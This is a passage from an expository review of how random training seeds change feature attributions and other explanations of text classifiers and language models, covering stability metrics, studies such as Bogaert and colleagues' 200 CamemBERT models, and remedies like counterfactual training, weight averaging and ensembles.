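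They conclude that the variance of all black-box explanation methods "will continue to persist until the models are fully robust" to changes of seed. They tested only three methods, which is too few to support a claim about all of them. Their abstract also mentions "counterfactual interpretations", but they did not test counterfactual edits.

### Nearly identical outputs

Müller and colleagues trained 20 recurrent networks to classify news, varying only the initial weights. The networks averaged 91 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and gave nearly identical probabilities. The average distance between two networks' outputs was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

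Müller and colleagues compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class, using five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME). The differences were large in most cases, whether they counted shared words among the top 11 or measured the distance between the attributions. Different initial weights alone are therefore enough to change the explanation, even when the predicted class is the same. They warn against reusing one model's explanation for another, even if the two perform similarly. A company that replaces a classifier with a retrained version would have to compute its explanations again.

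They also tried to rule out sampling error by rerunning the random methods ten times on each text and increasing the number of samples. This worked well for LIME: with 300 samples, two runs on the same network were on average only 0.012 apart. For Kernel SHAP the distance was still 0.95, which is very large for attributions that add up to a difference between two probabilities. Its results for news stories therefore probably contain a lot of explainer randomness.

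In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) did a similar test on four transformers: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained each model twice on each of four datasets, changing only the initial weights of the new layers on top of the pretrained network. The two versions made the same prediction on 88 to 98 percent of texts, and the researchers compared explanations only on those texts.

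One sentence described a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both versions of BERT classified the sentence as positive. The top six tokens for one version included "coloring" and "substance", while those for the other included "heart" and "suspense". Only "at" and "yarn" were in both sets, a Jaccard index of 2/10, or 20 percent. For another sentence, the two sets were identical.

As a control, Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a copy whose top layers they had replaced with random, untrained ones. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the top quarter of tokens. Two random selections of that size would score about 14 percent.

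| Method | Trained again with new initial weights | Untrained top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. For Integrated Gradients, the overlap between two trained versions ranged from 35 percent for RoBERTa on financial news to 82 percent for the smaller BERT on film reviews.

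The retrained model's gradient was no more similar to the original model's than the gradient of a model with untrained top layers was. The overlap of 68 percent is therefore evidently a poor measure of what the two trained models both learned from the task. Much of it probably comes from the pretrained layers they share and from the use of the unsigned L2 norm. The overlap for Kernel SHAP is better evidence of common learning because it fell by more than half when the top layers were untrained.

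Explanations are often more stable when they score whole sentences rather than tokens. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence attributions overlapped more than token attributions between two initialisations in 8 of 12 comparisons. For SHAP explanations of BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53 percent of cases. Part of this advantage comes from having fewer sentences than tokens to rank. In a review of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random rankings would agree on it a quarter of the time.

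### When are two models equally accurate?

The studies differ in how they decide that accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model. Müller and colleagues kept every model within 5 percentage points of the best, which is a generous margin, although their news classifiers were much closer than that. Bogaert and colleagues used a statistical test. They took the accuracies a and b of the best and worst models in a group and computed

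z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the average of a and b, and n is the number of test texts. They counted the group as equally accurate if z was below 1.96.

The 200 trained models ranged in accuracy from 93.1 to 96.6 percent on 1,000 test texts. This gives a z of 5.0, so the full group fails the test. The 100 most accurate models ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 percent and only just pass, with a z of 1.94. The paper lists a p-value of 0.32 for this group, but its formula gives about 0.03, and the threshold is 0.025. The 100 models with the closest accuracies ranged from 95.0 to 95.7 percent and pass easily, with a z of 1.05.

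Passing this test doesn't prove that the models are equally accurate. The best and worst of the 100 most accurate models differ by 12 errors in 1,000 texts. If their error rates differed by the same amount on 10,000 texts, z would be 6.1. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the size of the test set. If we treat the two scores as independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.5 to 2.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference or a fairly large one. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

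The two scores are not really independent, since the models classify the same texts. A paired test is more suitable because it uses only the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The best model made 34 errors and the worst 46. If they shared 30 of these errors, the test would compare the remaining 4 errors with 16, a significant difference. If they shared only 10, it would compare 24 with 36, which is not significant.

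Models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, accuracy averaged 85 percent and hardly varied between seeds, yet pairs of models gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. An attribution normally explains the predicted class, so on those questions the two models' attributions would explain different answers. Most of these studies therefore compare explanations only on texts where the predictions agree.

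### Two hundred versions of one classifier

Bogaert and colleagues trained their 200 models to tell news from opinion in articles by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, a harder task than sentiment. Each model was a copy of CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same 8,000 articles. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from pretraining. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which involves no sampling.

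To measure agreement, they took a text that all the models classified as news and collected one explanation from each of 100 models. They split the explanations into two halves of 50, joined each half end to end into a list, and computed the correlation between the two lists. For a text of 49 tokens, each list has 50 × 49 = 2,450 numbers. Each number in one list is paired with the number a different model gave the same token. The correlation would be 1 if all the models had the same explanation and about 0 if the explanations were random. They repeated the calculation with 10,000 different arrangements to get a confidence interval.

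| Models | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the closest accuracies | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

These correlations are low. For the first text, a token's relevance in one model explains only about 2 percent of the variation in its relevance in another, and for the second text, 14 to 18 percent. The objection about unequal accuracy matters little, because the results were nearly the same for all three groups, including the one that failed the test.

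A more serious limitation is that the correlations come from only two texts, of 49 and 51 tokens, while news articles in the collection average 360. The two texts also gave very different results. These results show that equally accurate models can have very different explanations, but averaging two texts would give a poor estimate for the task as a whole.

In heat maps for another news text, the highlights fell mostly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks with two of the seeds. With a third, they fell on political nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader might conclude that the model recognises news by its style or by its subject, depending on which map they saw. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, which always gives the same explanation but is less accurate.

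### Comparing each explanation with the average

With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs of explanations for every text. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, therefore compare each explanation with an average instead. In the version that later work uses, the stability of a text's explanations is

stability = average over all models s of corr(eₛ, ē₋ₛ)

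where eₛ is the explanation from model s and ē₋ₛ is the average explanation from all the other models. Leaving out model s matters because otherwise each explanation would be partly correlated with itself.

The result can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table above. Averaging over many models removes most of the noise, so a single explanation correlates better with the average than with another single explanation. If the explanations vary equally and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, each one's correlation with the average of many is about √ρ. A pairwise correlation of 0.15 therefore corresponds to a stability of nearly 0.4, and a stability of 0.7 means that explanations from two individual models correlate at only about 0.5. The pairwise correlation is more relevant to someone who sees one heat map from one model.

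*A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2024) earlier proposed a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how much the average relevance varies from word to word, and the noise is how much each word's relevance varies from model to model. This ratio can miss a change in how the words rank. Suppose two models give three words the relevance scores (0, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4), and another two give them (2, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 2). Both pairs have the average (1, 2, 3), and every score is 1 away from its word's average, so the ratio is the same. But the first two explanations rank the words identically and have a correlation of 1 with the average, while the other two rank different words highest and each have a correlation of 0.65 with the average.

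Correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the constant difference of 2 between the first two explanations. The 2025 paper recommends correlation for comparing texts, models and tasks, along with box plots that show how each word's relevance varies. Correlation seems the better choice for a heat map, where relative shades matter most.

The same paper compares CamemBERT models fine-tuned in full with models in which only the final layers were trained. When the pretrained layers were frozen, the seven most relevant words in a 51-word text came from only 10 words across 100 seeds. With full fine-tuning, most words in the text were among the top seven for at least one seed. This suggests that much of the variation arises when fine-tuning changes the pretrained layers.

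### When one word decides

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built tasks for which they knew the right explanation. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences whose class depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James". They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times, selected 100 equally accurate models, and used LRP to explain the models' predictions on 80 texts. Every model classified all the test sentences correctly.

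Stability was close to 1, and the explanations gave high relevance only to the name. LRP and fine-tuning therefore do not always produce correlations as low as those for CamemBERT. When only one word is useful for a task, models trained with different seeds use that word, and the explanations show this. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered stability slightly, and the difference was significant for all but one of the texts.

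In the next experiment, they replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, but only the absence of "John" now identified the second class. Attributions can only score words that are present, so they cannot reflect that absence. Stability for the second class fell to about 0.7.

Stability was 0.7 even though no word in these sentences was evidence for the class. Relevance spread at random would have given a stability near 0, but average relevance was higher at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The models shared this positional pattern, which raised the correlation. A stability of 0.7 on a real task could partly reflect the same effect, so researchers need a comparison of this kind before they can interpret a score. Loncour and colleagues leave open whether the effect disappears in longer texts.

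Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks. The French models told news from opinion with about 96 percent accuracy, and the English models sorted research abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8 percent accuracy. The stability of the explanations differed significantly between the tasks, and this difference was larger than the effects of word order and class. The researchers attribute it to vocabulary, since the words in an abstract indicate its subject more clearly than the words in an article indicate whether it is opinion. This is plausible and fits the experiments with names, but the tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and average length (148 and 339 tokens), so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

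People also differ in how they explain a classification. For *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked several readers to highlight the words that showed whether each of ten French articles was news or opinion. They compared these highlights with LRP explanations from fine-tuned models. The model explanations were not systematically more variable than the human ones, so variation between seeds doesn't necessarily make explanations less plausible. The comparison doesn't test whether any of the explanations is faithful.

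### Do counterfactual edits carry over to other seeds?

All of these results concern attributions. Anyone with several trained models can directly check whether a counterfactual edit carries over by finding an edit that changes one model's prediction, running the edited text through the others, and counting how many of their predictions also change. No published study appears to have done this for text classifiers that differ only in their random seed.

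Two studies come close to answering this question for text models. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) generated counterfactuals for a base model and tested them on 100 models with different random initialisations, and on another 100 that were each trained with one example left out. This is the right design, but the study did not cover text. *iFlip*, the system described earlier that revises an edit until the classifier's prediction changes, was tested on text to see whether its edits also worked on a classifier with a different architecture. Stopping at the first successful edit improved this transfer more than the choice of feedback did. However, two architectures differ in much more than their random seed, so the result can't show how much the seed matters.

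In the example of "superb" and "wonderful", changing "superb" to "dreadful" would change the prediction of the classifier that relies on "superb" but might not affect the other. Replacing both adjectives would change both predictions. Small edits are therefore probably less likely than large rewrites to work on another model. However, they are the most informative about a single classifier, whereas large rewrites reveal little about it.

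### What about larger models?

There also appears to be no published comparison of attributions across training seeds for a language model with more than a billion parameters. The largest models in the studies found here have a few hundred million parameters. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) trained one of these, DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict whether an exam question favours one group of students over another of equal ability. Two versions of the model were each trained with two seeds. Changing the seed made no visible difference to how well the model predicted, but the SHAP values from the two seeds had a correlation of only 0.66 for one version and 0.60 for the other.

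Maeda and Lu then applied the second version to eight pairs of groups and averaged the SHAP values from two seeds. For seven pairs, the estimated reliability of the average was between 0.61 and 0.75. For Native American and white students it was 0.21, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the two seeds. The model for that pair had the fewest training questions and explained only 4 percent of the variation in the outcome. When a model has learned little, its attributions may be mostly noise. These correlations pool the tokens of many questions, so they are not directly comparable with those for the two French texts.

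The main obstacle to testing larger models is computation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models takes so much computation. Bogaert and colleagues trained each of their 200 models with two passes through the data, at about four minutes per pass, which took roughly 27 hours in total on one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 1,700 hours for 200 seeds, but only 85 for ten. Madhyastha and Jain found large differences with ten seeds, so a first test seems feasible.

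The effect of retraining on explanations is hard to predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from scratch with different seeds and compared their next-token probabilities using relative entropy. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. This gives some reason to hope that the explanations of large models depend less on the seed. But the recurrent networks of Müller and colleagues had very different explanations despite almost identical outputs, so similar probabilities would not be enough to show that the explanations are similar.

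## Is an explanation that depends on the seed wrong, and can the dependence be removed?

Two classifiers that differ only in their random seed may both classify a review as positive while their heat maps highlight different words. The classifiers may really use different words, in which case faithful explanations should differ. The heat maps may instead depend on how the classifiers respond to incomplete texts, which the training data did not constrain. Or they may be mostly noise, with little connection to how either classifier treats ordinary reviews. The cause matters because a remedy that smooths away noise could also hide a real difference between the models.

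### When must two models have the same explanation?

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions only for networks whose outputs are the same on every input. It therefore doesn't require models trained with different seeds to have the same explanations just because they are equally accurate. Such models can misclassify different texts. Even if they label every test text alike, they can differ on other texts, and even if they label every possible text alike, they can give different probabilities.

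*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses the term "Rashomon set" for models that perform about equally well on every measure their developer checks. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A developer who checked how well the models handle reworded texts, as well as their accuracy, might find a reason to prefer one. But the developer would have to train many models to find out, and several might still be tied.

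Models that agree on every label can still have very different explanations. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier there is another that assigns the same labels but has completely different gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. An example with a single input x shows how the proof works. Suppose the original classifier's score is x, so it predicts the positive class when x is above zero, and its slope is 1 everywhere. A second score can be built from an unrelated function, sin x, by adding 2 where x is positive, subtracting 2 where x is negative, and joining the two pieces near zero. Because sin x always lies between −1 and 1, the new score has the same sign as x, so the labels are the same. At x = 3, however, its slope is cos 3 ≈ −0.99. A gradient explanation there would show x counting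 for the positive class in the first model and against it in the second, and both explanations would be correct.

This can happen even more easily with text, because word vectors are isolated points with no real words in between. Two networks could therefore give the same probability for every possible text and still have different slopes at each one.

### Do the models use different words?

In the earlier example of "a superb, wonderful film", one classifier relied on "superb" and the other on "wonderful", so their explanations ought to differ. Black and colleagues suspect that real networks also reach the same prediction in different ways, and that differing attributions are a sign of this. This inference assumes that the attributions are faithful, which is itself in doubt.

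Most texts offer many clues to their class, and different models may well rely on different ones, which could be why explanations vary between seeds. Experiments by Loncour and colleagues give this some support, because explanations hardly varied between seeds when a single name determined the class.

A more direct test would change the words that each explanation ranks highest and run both models on both versions. For the two classifiers above, the results would be:

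| Edited text | Classifier that relies on "superb" | Classifier that relies on "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| "a recent, wonderful film" | Loses its evidence | No change |
| "a superb, recent film" | No change | Loses its evidence |

If real classifiers showed this crossed pattern, the difference between their heat maps would reflect a difference in how they use the words, but it would not if both classifiers responded equally to both edits. The replacements should leave a natural text, as "recent" does here, to avoid the problem of incomplete texts.

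### Responses that the data never settled

A second toy model shows how that problem arises. It adds 2 to the score if "not" is present and subtracts 1 if "bad" is present, with no interaction between the two words. Suppose "not" appears only with "bad" in the training reviews.

| Text | First toy model | Second toy model |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is not bad | +1 | +1 |
| The plot is bad | −2 | −1 |
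| The plot is | 0 | 0 |
| The plot is not | −1 | +2 |

The models differ in sign only on "The plot is not", a fragment that nobody would submit as a review, but leave-one-out needs its score to compute the importance of "bad". That importance is 1 − (−1) = +2 in the first model and 1 − 2 = −1 in the second. One heat map would show "bad" as evidence for a positive review and the other as evidence against it, although the two models classify all the training reviews alike.

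Both numbers accurately describe what happens when someone deletes the word, but a user can't tell from them whether the models learned different things from the reviews. If the training data had included "The plot is not good", labelled as negative, the second model would have wrongly scored it +2, and training would have corrected the error. The data would then have determined how a model should treat "not" without "bad".

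Hase and colleagues object to explanations that depend on such fragments because the random seed, and not only the training data, then influences the importance scores. They call these explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example of a classifier for single words makes the problem especially clear. Replacing the only word in the input with a mask token always produces the same input, so

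importance of a word = f(word) − f(mask)

Suppose two versions of the classifier both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first version and 0.75 in the second. Nothing in the training data favours either probability for the mask token, yet this arbitrary number affects the explanation of every word. Hase and colleagues point out that it affects deletion tests in the same way, so a test score can depend on the seed even if the explanation does not.

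This argument does not make the explanations false. Someone whose classifier will receive cut-off messages needs to know how it treats fragments. The argument also can't explain all of the seed's influence, because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) never removes words, yet it gave very different explanations for the French news classifiers.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Gradients and LRP involve no sampling, but they can still pick up fine details of a network that barely affect its predictions. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, found evidence of this in networks that assess loan applicants and predict incomes. They made 20 copies of a trained network, added small random changes to the first layer of each, and combined the copies into one model. On a set of home-equity loans, this raised the agreement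 between the gradient explanations of different networks, measured on the top five features and their signs, from about 0.62 to 0.74, while accuracy stayed about the same. The random changes contain no information about the applicants, so some of the original disagreement probably came from details that did not matter for the task.

With larger random changes, however, agreement between seeds could keep rising while accuracy fell. A model that ignored its input would have perfectly stable explanations, so agreement is worth pursuing only if the model remains accurate.

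Black and colleagues provide a comparison for judging how bad the disagreement is. They measured how many of the top five features the explanations of two models shared for the same case, and how many the explanations of one model shared for two cases chosen at random.

| Dataset | Same case, different models | Different cases, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 83% | 46% |
| German credit | 27% | 20% |
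| Seizure detection | 12% | 14% |

For the income data, much of what an explanation shows about an individual case holds across models. For the German credit and seizure data, the gradients of two models for the same case were about as different as one model's gradients for two unrelated cases. This could still reflect real differences between the models, especially for German credit, which had only 800 examples and where at least two models disagreed on 57 percent of test cases. Real differences are a less plausible cause for the seizure data, where the models were about 97.5 percent accurate and gave conflicting predictions on only 6 percent of cases.

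Zafar and colleagues found that retrained text models had gradients no more similar than those of models with untrained top layers, which also points towards noise. Bogaert and colleagues suggest another source of instability. A large model uses many features of a text, including some that don't belong to any one word, but a heat map reduces them all to one number per word. If this makes explanations unstable, smaller models should have more stable ones, which researchers could test.

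All three causes probably contribute, and how much each matters depends on the task and the method. An explanation that depends on the seed may therefore still be correct about the model it came from, but it is wrong to present it as a finding about the data or as an explanation that would hold for any good model.

### Training on incomplete texts

If the problem comes from fragments unlike the texts a model was trained on, developers can train it on fragments too. In the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues, each text appears twice in a batch with the same label, once in full and once with only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with results ranging from a 1.5-point loss to a tiny gain. Accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also largely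 removed the effect of another arbitrary choice, whether to cut the hidden words, mask them or replace them with zero vectors.

In the toy example, this training would show both models "The plot is not" with a positive label, because the fragment comes from "The plot is not bad". The first model's score of −1 would have to rise, and the two models should then agree about "bad". But the fragment "The plot is" would appear with a positive label when taken from that review and a negative label when taken from "The plot is bad". The models would therefore learn how likely each label is, given the remaining words. A word's importance would then measure how much information it adds about the label beyond what the other words provide.

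A developer could reasonably choose a different training method. Feng and colleagues trained models to make uncertain predictions on reduced texts. If that training brought the score of "The plot is not" to 0, the importance of "bad" would be +1. With counterfactual training, the fragment's score could well rise above +1, which would make the importance negative. Either method gives the models' responses to the fragment a common cause, but the explanation then depends on which method the developer picked. That seems better than depending on the seed, because developers can state and defend their choice of method.

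Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their method removes the seed's influence. They trained ten models per dataset with different seeds to estimate the uncertainty of their test scores. Comparing the explanations of such models before and after counterfactual training would directly test the remedy. Like the remedy of Feng and colleagues, counterfactual training produces a new model.

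*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model from the start of its training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies at random from none to all, so the mask token comes to mean "no information here". It can then serve as the baseline for Integrated Gradients without the usual worry that the model has never seen a fully masked text. This solves only part of the problem, because training covers only the two ends of the path from mask to word. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole path as familiar to the model.

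Steerling-8B also passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. Before training, the developers compiled more than 33,000 named concepts, such as topics and writing styles, and labelled the training text with them. The score of each output token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Madsen and colleagues argue that this limits the effect of the seed, because every training run uses the same named concepts, the same baseline and the same way of adding up contributions. A fixed list makes explanations easier to compare, but two runs could still give the concept "sport" very different weights for the same sentence. The unnamed concepts have no shared labels, so they would be hard to match between runs.

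The loss in performance from this design is difficult to judge. The base model averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced efficiency slightly, and the reduction did not grow with model size.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy keeps a single model but makes its training less erratic. Madhyastha and Jain maintained a running average of the weights throughout training:

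average ← average + (current weights − average) / (t + 1)

where t is the number of updates so far. After each pass through the data, the average replaced the current weights, and training continued from there. In a second version, the average included only updates that moved the weights further than recent ones had.

The best-known result, a 72 percent reduction in instability, is the average fall in the standard deviation of accuracy across ten seeds, for convolutional networks on six datasets. On the tweets about drug side effects, for example, the standard deviation fell from 2.65 points to 0.54. Average accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, but it dropped from 87.4 to 85.9 percent on the diabetes records.

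Explanations became more stable too, but the evidence is less precise. In one comparison, the relative entropy between the attention weights of different models fell by about 60 percent. Madhyastha and Jain also found more overlap among the top 20 percent of words, which is important because flatter attention could lower the relative entropy even if the models agreed no better about which words matter. For gradients and LIME, they graph the improvements but give no overall percentage.

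This remedy adds almost no computation and leaves only one model to run and explain. But it averages weights only within each training run, and different runs still start from different initial weights. If the explanation from one run highlights "superb" and the explanation from another highlights "wonderful", there is no reason to expect them to agree after averaging. The experiments also used small networks trained for a single task, so they don't show how well the method would work for a large pretrained model.

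### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Black and colleagues developed selective ensembles, which can refuse to answer:

1. Train several models that differ only in the seed.
2. Let each model vote for a class.
3. Test whether the lead of the most popular class over the runner-up could easily be due to chance.
4. Return the most popular class if the lead is significant, and otherwise abstain.

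With ten models and the usual 5 percent threshold, a vote must be at least nine to one to be significant (p = 0.02), since eight to two gives p = 0.11. Five models are too few because even a unanimous vote gives p = 0.06, and ensembles of five abstained every time in the experiments.

Ensembles of ten models never gave conflicting answers on the test data. They abstained on 29 percent of the German credit cases and on 3 to 6 percent of cases in the other six datasets. The method's theory guarantees only that an ensemble is unlikely to return a class different from the one most models would choose. It doesn't cover explanations, which can differ completely even when all the models predict the same class. Black and colleagues averaged the models' gradients, which roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. Abstaining added a noticeable further improvement only where it was frequent, as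 for German credit.

Ley and colleagues concentrated on explanations. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights, and compared ensembles that had no networks in common. To get more from each network, they added random changes to its weights, as described above. They also trained curves that connect pairs of networks:

w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

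where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks and t runs from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ so that every network along the curve performs well, which supplies extra members for the ensemble. The table shows how often two SmoothGrad explanations had the same top five features with the same signs.

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four with both additions |
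|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| Adult income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Home-equity loans | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Credit card default | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

This measure is strict because it counts one different feature as complete failure. Even so, the results on the two datasets with the most features are a reason for concern about text, where a review can contain hundreds of words.

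A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many text models an ensemble would need. If any two explanations have a correlation of ρ, the averages of two separate groups of k explanations have a correlation of about

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the two French texts of Bogaert and colleagues, averaging ten explanations would raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.64 for the first text and from 0.42 to 0.88 for the second. Reaching 0.9 would take about 51 models for the first text and 13 for the second.

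### Whose explanation is the average?

An averaged explanation may not describe any model that anyone uses. For the two toy models, the average importance of "bad" is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. Deleting "bad" turns the review negative under the first model and makes it more positive under the second. A user who trusted the average would expect the score to fall slightly but stay positive, which is wrong for both models.

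One reply is to put the whole ensemble into use. The average score of the two toy models is

0.5 for "not" − 1.5 for "bad" + 2 if both are present

This gives "The plot is not bad" a score of 1 and "The plot is not" a score of 0.5, so deleting "bad" does lower the score by 0.5. The same holds for gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, because the attributions of an average model are the average of the individual models' attributions. It does not hold exactly for an ensemble that decides by majority vote, like those of Black and colleagues, because a vote is not an average of scores. The main drawback is that an ensemble of ten models needs ten times the computation for every prediction.

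Another reply is that the choice of a single model was itself arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues make this point even about a perfectly faithful explanation. Bogaert and colleagues describe a court that uses an automated system to reach a judgment. If equally good versions of the system gave quite different reasons, giving the defendant the reasons from one version would be partly arbitrary, however sensible they sounded. This is a good argument against relying on a single model in court. But if the court did rely on one, the defendant would still need to know what that model did. An average over models the court never used would instead show what the training procedure tends to produce.

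### Showing the spread or choosing a simpler model

Developers can report the variation instead of hiding it in an average. Bogaert and colleagues drew a box plot for each word, showing its relevance across 100 equally accurate models. Users can rely on one model's heat map as a fair summary if the boxes are narrow, but not if they are wide. The plots are harder to read than a heat map, though, because every word in the texts mattered to at least some of the models.

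Box plots also treat each word separately. If half the models rely on "superb" and half on "wonderful", the plots show that the importance of both words varies, but not that each model uses only one of them. Clustering the explanations would show this. Bogaert and colleagues think a few clusters, each with a sensible interpretation, would be less troubling than a spread with no clear groups. This seems right, because a user can make sense of two alternative reasons more easily than a hundred slightly different heat maps.

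The variation disappears with a model whose training has only one solution, such as the logistic regression that Bogaert and colleagues trained on linguistic features. That regression classified 88.9 percent of the test articles correctly, compared with 95.4 to 96.6 percent for the 100 most accurate transformers.

They then tried to narrow the gap by using the transformers to find new features. They ranked words by average relevance in each of ten transformers and kept those that were in the top hundred in at least five. From these words they derived nine more features, including the proportion of verbs such as "declared" that introduce a quotation. Accuracy rose to 89.6 percent, which was not a significant improvement. On articles from a different newspaper it did rise significantly, from 76.8 to 80.6 percent, but the best transformer reached 90.5 percent. Researchers can therefore still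 get useful hypotheses from explanations that are too unstable to trust individually, if they keep only what recurs across seeds.

The simple model's heat maps were stable but not fully faithful, because two of its 19 features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, describe the whole article, and no individual word could show their effect. The loss of accuracy probably isn't acceptable for sorting a news archive, but a slightly less accurate model with one definite set of reasons may be the better choice for a decision that someone has a right to challenge.

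### Does looking inside the model avoid the problem?

Explanations based on a model's internal components, rather than its input words, are also affected by chance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal vectors into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained with different seeds learned different features. In some tests, autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones. Because the autoencoder produces the explanation, this is explainer randomness, and it would occur even without retraining the language model. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Méloux and colleagues that explanations made after training are not identifiable, which means that the same evidence can fit several of them equally well.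 The same problem applies to circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as performing a particular task. A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the only one that does, and a model retrained with another seed may perform the task with a different circuit.

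## What can be explained when a model writes its answer by random draws?

A classifier gives the same output every time it reads the same text, but a language model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same question differently each time. Because each drawn token joins the context for the next draw, the probability of a whole answer y with T tokens, given a prompt x, is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × p(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

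Each generated token is an output of one step and an input to every later step. An explanation can cover one token, the whole answer, or the range of answers the model might have given.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the review "The plot is not bad" is positive. The model first writes either "It is praise" or "It is a complaint", then "Yes" or "No". It writes "It is praise" with probability 0.7 for the full review, but only 0.02 if "not" is missing. After "It is praise", the probability of "Yes" is 0.95 with "not" in the review and 0.90 without it. After "It is a complaint", it is 0.05 either way. If the model happens to write "It is praise. Yes", leave-one-out gives "not" a different importance for each target:

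| Target of the explanation | With "not" | Without "not" | Importance of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", given "It is praise" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The whole answer, "It is praise. Yes" | 0.665 | 0.018 | 0.647 |
| The chance of "Yes" over all possible answers | 0.68 | 0.067 | 0.613 |

The word "not" has little effect on the final token, because the model's own first sentence has nearly determined that token, but it has a large effect on the other two targets. The last row also can't be computed from a single answer, because it includes the answers in which the model called the review a complaint.

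### Five choices behind one attribution

Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone specifies an "Attribution Contract". This consists of five choices: the output to explain, the process by which the model generates text, the score to divide up, the tokens that can receive attribution, and what to hold fixed.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution for "noir", most of the weight falls on "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next word. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, the weight concentrates on "black". Both attributions are correct. A third option is to explain all four French words at once in terms of the prompt.

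Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the answers that a small model, OLMoE, gave to 120 short factual questions. When any earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own tokens received on average 29 percent of the total in absolute value, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and formatting tokens 36 percent. Much of the formatting share fell on the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention but carries no content. The difficulty arises because generated tokens are both outputs and inputs for later tokens, not because of random draws, since the model always chose its most probable token in this experiment. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and the proportions could be different for long ones.

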